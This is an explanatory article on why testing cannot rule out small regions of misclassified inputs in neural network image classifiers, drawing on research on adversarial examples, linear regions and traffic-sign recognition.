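# Why testing alone cannot rule out small unsafe regions in the inputs of neural networks

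## What is an unsafe pocket?

An unsafe pocket is a small region of a neural network's possible inputs where the network gives a wrong and potentially dangerous output. The region is so small that ordinary tests rarely include an input from it. Unsafe pockets matter most in perception, where automated cars and aircraft use neural networks to turn camera images into labels such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and other software brakes or steers based on those labels. Such a network is a very large formula, often with millions of constants, which a computer has tuned on labelled example images. Nobody writes down the network's rules, so engineers cannot check it by reading them. They mostly judge it by running it on images that were not used for tuning and counting its mistakes. A network often makes very few mistakes on these images, but it can still fail on an image that looks to a person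 exactly like one it got right.

### From a photograph to a point

A stop sign cropped from a camera image and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels can be described by 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. These numbers fix a point in the input space, the set of all possible inputs to the network, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The input space has one dimension for each of the 3,072 numbers. A second photograph of the same sign, taken a moment later, is a different point. Most points are not photographs of anything, and an image with randomly chosen values looks like television static.

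Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used a stop sign of this size from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs in 43 classes. Their network labelled the sign correctly, with a confidence of 1.0. A search of about 20 minutes found an altered version that the same network labelled as a 30 speed limit, with a confidence of 0.79.

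The network's layers turn the 3,072 numbers into a label. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. This is usually the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In a toy example from *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), the first two units of a hidden layer compute sums of 1 and −2 for the input (0, 1), and the ReLU outputs 1 and 0. The last layer has one unit per class, so a GTSRB network outputs 43 scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

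The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Writing $s_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class,

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x).$$

A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the input. Networks usually turn scores into confidences with a function called softmax, which makes the difference between two scores equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences. For the altered stop sign, a confidence of 0.79 for the speed limit leaves at most 0.21 for "stop", so if this network used softmax, the margin was at most ln(0.21/0.79), or about −1.3.

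The decision boundary is the surface where the margin is zero and the predicted class changes. The scores of such a network change continuously with the input, so a straight line from the original stop sign to the altered one must cross this boundary. Continuity also means that any point with a negative margin has neighbours with a negative margin, so a misclassified image always lies inside a region of misclassified inputs. However, that region may be so thin that it contains no other image with whole-number pixel values.

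Whether two images are close depends on how we measure distance. Common measures are the largest change to any single value, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the number of values that differ. A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a stated distance $d$ of a given input, under the chosen measure. The same change can be small under one measure and large under another. A 5 by 5 pixel sticker on the stop sign changes at most 75 of the 3,072 values, which is a small change when measured by the number of values that differ. But any of those 75 values can go from 0 to 255, which is the maximum possible distance when measured by the largest change to a single value.

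An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that the network misclassifies even though it lies close to a correctly classified input and a person would give both the same label. The altered stop sign is one. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that the name is a historical accident and that the mismatch between the network and a person does not need an adversary. A pocket is the region around an adversarial example, which is itself a single point.

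### Average error and safety at a point

The usual measure of a classifier is its risk, the probability that it misclassifies an image drawn from some distribution. Test accuracy estimates one minus the risk. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues instead define safety for an individual decision. A network is safe at an image $x$, for a given region around $x$, if it assigns every input in the region the same class as $x$. This definition does not depend on the distribution. The user chooses the region, assuming that a person would give everything in it the same label.

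This definition asks for sameness and says nothing about correctness. A network that labels the stop sign as a speed limit throughout the region would satisfy it. The condition one wants for a vehicle is that the margin stays positive over the whole ball:

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le d.$$

Neither low risk nor safety at a point implies the other. A network that outputs "stop" for every image is safe at every point under the definition, but it misclassifies every sign that isn't a stop sign. A pocket that holds a billionth of the probability adds only a billionth to the risk, too little to show up in any test report, but it makes the statement about "every $x'$" false.

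*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates how robust the network is in each, and weights the cells by how often the vehicle or other application will meet them. This gives a probability of misclassification per input. The paper demonstrates the method on simplified case studies, probably because the number of cells grows so quickly with the number of dimensions. Cutting each of the stop sign image's 3,072 dimensions in half already produces more than $10^{924}$ cells.

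### What an accuracy of 99.9% leaves open

*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports 99.90% accuracy on 7,842 held-out GTSRB images, which is about eight mistakes. A very tight ball around the 32 by 32 stop sign contains every image in which each colour value stays the same or moves one step up or down, a change no one could see. With three choices for each of 3,072 values, the ball contains $3^{3072}$ images, a number with 1,466 digits (or somewhat fewer images if some values are already 0 or 255).

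If the stop sign image is one of the 7,842 test images, the test has covered one image in its ball, but if it is a photo that a car will take tomorrow, the test has almost certainly covered none. The reported accuracy would be 99.90% whether the network classified all the untested images in the ball correctly or got them all wrong.

A trained network will usually give the same label to a correctly classified image after a slight random change, but high accuracy does not guarantee this. *PixelDefend* (2017) shows this with a deliberately bad classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier combines a normal network, which is 92.0% accurate, with a second model that rates how typical an image is, and it outputs a random label whenever the rating is poor. Only 175 of the 10,000 test images rate poorly, compared with 9,874 of 10,000 images with slight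 random noise. The combined classifier would therefore score about 90.6% on the test set and about 11% on noisy copies of the same images. The normal network alone still scores 87.3% on the noisy copies, and the paper attributes this tolerance to the way such networks generalise.

A network that tolerates random noise can still have unsafe pockets. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of traffic-sign classes apart. For the median pair, test accuracy was 98.5%, and a gradient-based search found an adversarial example for 77% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable images, with each change up to twice the size of the adversarial one. In the median case, only 0.36% of the vulnerable images were misclassified after at least one of the random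 changes.

### Probability, nearness and the reach of the sensors

The word "pocket" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely finds. This description combines low probability with closeness to an ordinary image. For a vehicle, it is better to consider these properties separately, and to consider also whether the sensors could ever produce such inputs.

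How much probability a region holds depends on where the inputs come from. Snow-covered signs are very unlikely in a test set collected in summer, but fairly likely in a northern January. An attacker can also change the distribution. After someone glues a sticker to a stop sign, every passing car receives an input that was almost impossible the day before. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) focus on "operational" adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of appearing in later use. They argue that testing effort devoted to unrealistic or very rare examples may do little to improve the reliability users experience.

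An unsafe region's nearness is how small a change could move an ordinary image into it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured one version of this in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They used a search to choose the colours of a square patch covering 2.4% of a GTSRB image, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 76.6%.

Those patches were digital, and a computer can set each pixel of a stored image to an exact value. Pixel values from a camera cannot be controlled this precisely, because light, distance, viewing angle and electronic noise disturb them all at once. A printed sticker is more likely to keep its effect when seen through a camera, but the effect on a whole vehicle is still uncertain. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published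 sticker attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect. However, they had computed the stickers on publicly available networks, so the failures do not show that the networks in those cars are free of pockets.

A region can have any one of these properties without the others. A stop-sign image altered by an exact pattern of one-step pixel changes is very close to the original, but its probability is negligible and no camera may ever record it. Static also has almost no probability, but it is far from every photograph. A change of lighting alters nearly every number in the image, so the new point is far from the original, yet cameras record such changes daily. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on the ten largest GTSRB classes in which ordinary classifiers were only about 50% accurate across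 a shift from night-time to daytime brightness. This failure is serious, but it is not a pocket, because any test set with a fair share of both dark and bright images would expose it.

### Rare situations are a different problem

Some situations are improbable but easy for anyone to describe and recognise. One is an unusual vehicle. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had to recall its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit a truck that was being towed. Another is a flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car met flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected it, slowed down and drove on. Because the system detected the water, a pocket in its perception is a poor explanation for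 the failure, which came afterwards, in the decision to proceed.

Engineers can address failures in floods by flooding a test track, collecting more pictures of floods, or keeping the cars off the road when it rains hard. Waymo took the last approach as an interim remedy, using weather rules and map changes to narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system may operate. Floods were still a problem that November, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026), but everyone knew what to look for. Engineers cannot write a similar rule for a pocket, because no description in words separates the stop-sign images inside it from those outside. A pocket is also harder to reproduce than a flood, because moving the camera by a centimetre may take the image out of the pocket and make the fault disappear.

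The two can coincide, of course. A photograph of a flooded road has a perturbation ball around it like any other.

### Three kinds of evidence

Random tests draw inputs from some distribution and count the errors to estimate the risk. A guided search, or attack, looks for misclassified inputs by following a rule, usually based on the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest). Finding one such input shows that the network is unsafe there. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property, such as a positive margin, holds for every input in a stated set.

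Searching for harmful patches and trying to prove that none exist can give very different results for the same system. Saxena and colleagues wrapped their standard network in PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with masks and, for some images, allows a proof that no patch of the stated size can change the label. This system classified 96.1% of 2,000 test images correctly. With the patches from the search added, it classified 74.6% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 4.8%. Retraining the network on masked signs raised the share with a proof to 60.0%. Before the retraining, about 70% of the images had withstood the search but had no proof, so nobody knows whether a harmful patch exists for them. The search also targeted the network without the masks, so one that targeted the whole system might have found more harmful patches.

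## How can non-linear layers create a pocket?

Three ReLUs are enough to make an unsafe pocket. Take a network with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, for which the same class is always correct. Its three ReLUs switch on at slightly different values of $x$, and the network adds up their outputs with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.500) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.501) + \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.502).$$

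The margin is $m(x) = 1 - 2000\,g(x)$.

Below 0.500 all three ReLUs output zero, so $g$ is 0. At 0.500 the first one switches on and $g$ starts to rise, reaching 0.001 at $x = 0.501$. There the second one switches on, and its weight of −2 turns the rise into an equally steep fall. By 0.502 $g$ is back at 0, and the third ReLU keeps it there. The margin is therefore 1 except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it drops to −1 at 0.501 and then rises back to 1. It is negative only between 0.5005 and 0.5015, so the network misclassifies one thousandth of its inputs.

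To do this, the margin has to fall by 2 over a distance of 0.001, which is an average slope of 2,000. Any narrow pocket surrounded by inputs classified by a large margin needs steep sides. If the margin is $a$ at one input and $-b$ at another input a distance $w$ away, it falls at an average rate of $(a+b)/w$ between them. The sides can be gentle only where the margin is already small. For example, going from 0.01 to −0.01 over a distance of 0.001 takes an average slope of 20.

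Deep networks can have steep slopes because the slopes of successive layers multiply. For each of the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation steps between layers. The real slopes may be far lower, so this high limit does not show that nearby adversarial examples exist, though a low enough limit would rule them out.

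### From one input to thousands

The same trick works with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. The network computes $g$ for every input separately and misclassifies only when the sum of the $g(x_i)$ exceeds $(d - 0.5) \times 0.001$. One more ReLU, in a second layer, is enough for this:

$$m(x) = 1 - 2000\,\mathrm{relu}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} g(x_i) - 0.001\,(d-1)\right).$$

No $g(x_i)$ can be larger than 0.001, so the sum passes the threshold only if every one of them is above 0.0005. All $d$ inputs must therefore lie between 0.5005 and 0.5015. The pocket is a diamond shape with a volume of $0.001^d/d!$, and it fits inside a cube with sides of 0.001, which fills $0.001^d$ of the input space. The cube takes up a millionth of the space with two inputs, and $10^{-9216}$ of it with the 3,072 numbers of the stop-sign image.

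Stored pixel values come in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, and none of them falls between 0.5005 and 0.5015, so this pocket contains no storable images. If we move the centre of each bump from 0.501 to 128/255, the pocket contains exactly one, a plain grey square with every value at 128, and the network classifies all the other $256^{3072} - 1$ images correctly.

The construction proves that pockets are possible, but training might never produce a similar network, because the three ReLUs have to cancel almost perfectly. In the one-input network, their weights in the margin are −2000, 4000 and −2000. If the middle weight were 3996, a tenth of a percent smaller, the network would also misclassify every input above 0.751, and a few tests would reveal the fault.

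### How many bends a network can have

At any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. A linear region is a part of the input space where no ReLU switches, so the whole network is a single linear function there. The one-input network has four linear regions, which meet at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Its decision boundary is at 0.5005 and 0.5015, the midpoints of the two middle regions, so the label generally does not change at the edge of a linear region.

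A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ linear regions, one for each combination of units being on or off. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) showed that deep networks can have far more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. In a single layer, each unit makes one straight cut through the input space, so 96 units with two inputs give at most 4,657 regions.

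Later layers do better because earlier ones can fold the input space. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value of $x$, for example, which lays the negative half of the number line on top of the positive half. Whatever the next layer does at 0.3 then also happens at −0.3. With more units, a longer version of the alternating sum in $g$ zigzags between 0 and 1 and lays many intervals on top of each other. Each further layer can fold the result again, so the number of copies multiplies. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units (96 units again), the theorem of Montúfar and colleagues guarantees that some choice of weights gives at least

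$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{32}{2} \right\rfloor^{2} \times \left\lfloor \tfrac{32}{2} \right\rfloor^{2} \times \left(1 + 32 + 496\right) \approx 34.7 \text{ million}$$

linear regions. If the last layer made a pocket in the folded space, the pocket would reappear in every copy. In principle, then, depth allows a modest network to have an enormous number of pockets.

Trained networks fall far short of this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, discuss a known construction that produces a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ units, so 64 units give about a million teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of the structure disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently small change to the weights preserves every region. Both can be right, because the change may need to be much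 smaller than the noise Hanin and Rolnick added.

Hanin and Rolnick also proved that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units. They then counted the regions while networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the number stayed within a small factor of its starting value. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which forces the network to memorise. A network with three layers of 32 units still had only about 96 regions along a line, although its layout allows up to $33^3$, or 35,937. With only two classes, the margin could change sign at most once per region, so a line with 96 regions could pass through at most 48 pockets.

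Their explanation is that a unit adds many regions only if its input crosses the switching point many times. This requires either very large swings or careful coordination of many weights. Random starting weights rarely provide either, and training by small gradient steps does not seem to produce them easily. The hand-built pocket needs both: a slope of 2,000 and three units that cancel.

A newer count is consistent with this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with the same layout of three layers of 32 units on random points in a square with random labels, and counted every linear region in the square. The networks started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, those trained on 500 points had about 4,200 regions and those trained on 10,000 points had 41. The networks trained on 10,000 points had failed to form a useful decision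 boundary, so a low count can also be a sign that a network hasn't learned its task.

Trained networks can still have room for pockets, because these low counts are for lines and flat slices of the input space. For the full 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, Hanin and Rolnick prove an upper bound of $2^{192}$ regions per unit of volume (about $6 \times 10^{57}$) for a network of 192 units, which is too high to be a practical limit. A pocket also needs very few regions (the one-input network has four in total). *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that earlier empirical studies covered only small networks, and that researchers disagree on whether the density of regions is a good measure of a network's complexity.

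Linear regions can also help find small areas of unexpected behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes a program that follows a straight line through the input space and calculates exactly where each unit switches, which gives the network's output at every point on the line. They applied it to a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. Along a line of head-on encounters at varying distances, the advice changed to "strong left" for a short stretch inside a longer stretch of "weak left". A plot of sampled points had missed the short stretch. A sharper turn in the same direction may be harmless, but the example shows that a trained network can have a narrow region of different output that nobody put there.

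### What training leaves unconstrained

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is the sum of one penalty per training example. Outputs at other inputs don't affect the loss. If no training input falls between 0.500 and 0.502, the network with the hand-built pocket has the same loss as a network whose margin is 1 everywhere. Training changes the outputs between the examples only indirectly, because the network computes them with the same weights.

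*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes a case in which this influence is missing. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent changes only the weights between the input and the hidden units. Each step changes a unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training images. Suppose that one pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The sum is then always 0 at that pixel, so the pixel's weights keep the random values they had before training. They have no effect until someone brightens the pixel. The same holds for any direction in input space that is perpendicular to every training image.

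They prove that the network's output is steep in these unused directions. If $\ell$ of the $d$ directions are unused and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are on, then at any input that itself has no component in the unused directions, the slope there is, with high probability, at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half of the units on and half of the directions unused, this is about 0.35, much smaller than the slope of 2,000. But typical inputs get longer as the number of dimensions grows, while the output that a change has to overcome grows much more slowly. Under further conditions, a change that is small compared with the image therefore flips the label.

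Those conditions are strict. The proof that the label flips requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for an image of 3,072 numbers allows no more than eight hidden units. Real images also vary in most directions. For CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues found that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%, so the others still give training a little information. Still, the mechanism is plausible for larger networks, and it suggests two remedies. In their analysis, starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large weights during training made networks more robust in the unused directions. The same small change can flip the labels of many inputs at once, so the result is not a pocket of the hand-built kind.

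Training seems to make the function smoother closer to the data. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which linear regions moved away from the training examples and towards the decision boundary late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links a low density of regions to outputs that vary less, and so to robustness. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) also cites a finding of strong robustness near the training data. Even so, a search found errors very close to ordinary images.

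### The search that found the first examples

For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network output $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value within the range of a valid image. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r, l)$, where the loss is low when the network gives the label $l$ a high score, and $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. They used a version of L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, that keeps pixel values within their limits. By varying $c$, they looked for the smallest distortion that still produced the wrong label. The method can find a larger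 change than necessary, so the nearest error may be closer than the one it found.

They ran the search on several small MNIST classifiers, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on about 10 million YouTube images. It succeeded for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel's value. AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph they displayed.

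The MNIST results include a comparison with random noise. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column gives the average distortion at which the search made the network misclassify every training image.

| Network | Test error | Distortion for 100% error | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
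| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The network with two hidden layers of 100 units got every image wrong when adversarial distortion averaged 0.058. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, and noise five times as large as the adversarial distortion caused a 5% error rate. At a standard deviation of 1, when a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%.

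The hidden layers in these MNIST networks used sigmoid units, which bend smoothly, so a pocket does not require sharp corners like those of the ReLU. The search also found inputs that the first three networks misclassified, although two of them needed noticeably more distortion. These three networks have no hidden layer, which counts against any explanation that relies on deep non-linear layers.

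Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless suggested such an explanation. Their low-probability pockets would almost never turn up in a test set, but would be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so almost every test image would have one nearby. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that is meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It classifies irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers incorrectly. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test. Yet there are rational numbers as close as you like to any number, and it gets all of them wrong. Tanay and Griffin then ask why training would produce such a strange rule.

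An ordinary neural network can't behave like this classifier. Because its scores change continuously, an image with a positive margin has a small error-free ball around it, whereas no interval on the number line is free of rational numbers. At most, every image has an error a short distance away. The noise results fit this, but they don't show that the errors lie in pockets. Random noise in 784 dimensions hardly moves an image in any particular direction, so a flat decision boundary close to the images, as Tanay and Griffin propose, would produce much the same results.

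### Errors that carry over to other networks

If pockets came from one network's random starting weights, a second network should have them in different places. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half. Then they altered the test images until the first network got all of them wrong, and gave the altered images to the other two.

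The second network, which had seen the same training images, misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. The third network, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%. Its error was 2.4% with random noise of about the same size and 2.1% on the unaltered test images, so the effect at this distance is real but modest. Increasing the size of each change from about 0.06 to 0.1, while keeping its direction, made the effect much larger. The error of the second network rose to 98% and that of the third to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. Two networks that have no training image in common therefore share many of their weak directions. The cause must lie at least partly in the kind of data or the training method, which were the same for both.

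The regions that the search found on MNIST extend well beyond the point where it first entered them. The first network still misclassified every image after the change had been enlarged by about 60%. In the hand-built network, by contrast, moving a typical input 60% further than the distance to its nearest error would take it out the other side of the pocket, and the label would be correct again.

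## Is non-linearity the real cause, and are the pockets small?

A classifier with no hidden layer cannot have a pocket like the hand-built one. Its scores are weighted sums of the inputs, so with two classes the decision boundary is one flat surface, and each class occupies one whole side. Yet the 2013 search needed about the same distortion to fool a linear MNIST classifier as to fool a network with two hidden layers, so errors very close to ordinary images do not require non-linearity.

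### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear score for the correct class,

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

and suppose that each input may change by at most $\epsilon$. The score falls furthest if every input moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers it. Inputs with positive weights go down, inputs with negative weights go up, and the score drops by

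$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

If each input instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The stop-sign image has 3,072 inputs, so if the weights are all of equal size, the coordinated change is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as large as the random one.

Coordinated changes that shift each of the 3,072 values by 1/255 of its range, too little for anyone to see, move the score as much as switching 12 of the values from 0 to 255. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score about a fifth as much as one such switch.

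Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to behave almost linearly, because ReLU networks consist of linear pieces and engineers keep other kinds of network in a nearly linear range, where they are easier to train. To test this, they used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient of the loss at an image once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. This single step finds the worst possible change of that size for a linear classifier with two classes, but it could easily fail for a strongly curved function.

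An adversarial change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused a classifier without hidden layers to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test images. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. On a photograph, changing each pixel value by about one intensity level was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

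Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so a change that lowers the score in one lowers it in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to the classifier without hidden layers. Where both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Adversarial examples computed for just one of the twelve still gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%. Averaging should have removed most of these errors if they were specific to individual networks.

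### Why is the boundary so close?

The factor of 55 explains why random noise misses errors that a coordinated change finds, but not why the errors are so close. Tanay and Griffin point out that the coordinated change and the score it has to overcome both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, provided the typical weights and pixel values stay the same.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. The Euclidean distance needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but spread over all the pixels, the change stayed at about 0.16 per pixel.

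A linear classifier with many inputs can be free of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 by 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black for one class and all white for the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. For an image to reach the decision boundary, all 5,000 pixels on the right have to change by 0.5, which turns them mid-grey, and a person could not name the class of that image either.

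Tanay and Griffin also argue that the problem is weaker in linear classifiers than in deep ones. The changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the changes that fool GoogLeNet look like faint noise. This comparison is less convincing because the images differ as well as the classifiers. On MNIST, fooling deep networks took about as much distortion as fooling the least penalised linear classifier.

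Their own explanation is that the boundary can tilt towards the data. Suppose that images of two classes differ clearly in one direction of the input space and hardly vary in another. A boundary that leans towards the second direction still sorts almost every real image correctly, because real images have almost no component there, but it runs much closer to them. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in the first direction and one millionth in the second. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but for an image one unit away from the boundary in the first direction, it cuts the shortest distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16.

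Training can cause such a tilt when it gains a little accuracy by using directions in which the images barely vary. Tanay and Griffin found that a weak penalty on the weights led to overfitting and strong adversarial examples, while a very strong penalty made the classifier behave as if it compared each image with the average of each class. This fits the 2013 results for linear classifiers, where classifiers trained with a stronger penalty took more distortion to fool. The mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so applying it to deep networks is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

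Some of these faint directions may be useful for classification. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that adversarial examples contain features that help to distinguish the classes but are easy to disturb. A new classifier can learn the classes from adversarial examples alone. This would be hard to explain if the examples were accidents of one network's weights, because a second network would then have nothing to learn from them. On this view, training rewards a network for responding to faint patterns, and the response counts as an error because people do not use those patterns.

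A newer hypothesis attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions must overlap slightly. Suppose the feature for "stop sign" overlaps by 0.03 with each of a thousand others. An attack that shifts each of the others by 0.03 in the right direction then shifts "stop sign" by 0.9, because small changes to many features add up just as small changes to many pixels do. If the hypothesis is right, networks trained to resist attacks should pack fewer features into the same units. Researchers have tested it much less than the older explanations and don't yet know how much of the weakness of large image classifiers it explains.

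These explanations overlap considerably. A faint but useful pattern can tilt the boundary, and many small changes along that pattern then add up. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* that no explanation had yet been fully accepted.

### How linear is a network near an image?

Sotoudeh and Thakur used their line-following program to test the linear explanation. They counted the linear regions crossed by the straight line from an image to a copy altered with the fast gradient sign method. If the network were linear over this distance, the whole line would lie in one region, but it crossed many. They also compared each line with one of the same length in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the line towards the adversarial example crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random one, but for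 a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or lower.

Having many regions would not matter if the network had roughly the same slope in all of them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

That is right for the strict assumption that an image and its adversarial copy lie in the same linear region. But the attack only needs the step chosen at the original image to increase the loss on balance. For example, a gradient that keeps its direction but becomes three and a half times as steep differs from the original by 250%, and it would make the attack stronger. The high success rate of the single-step attack suggests that at least the gradient's direction often stays similar enough for the attack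 to work.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist small changes had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance. This finding is harder to count as support for either side. They leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or something else causes both.

Li and colleagues tried to test linearity by training MNIST networks with different penalties to shrink the weights, then attacking them with the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no penalty was consistently best, but networks with smaller weights were less confident in their errors. A penalty on the weights is a weak test of linearity because halving all the weights and constants in the last layer halves every score, which lowers confidence without changing any label or the decision boundary.

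### A flat boundary can survive a million noisy tests

A flat boundary can produce errors that are both very close and very rare. Suppose that an image lies at a distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This part is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many inputs there are. If $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

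$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability $\mu$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to judge whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close.

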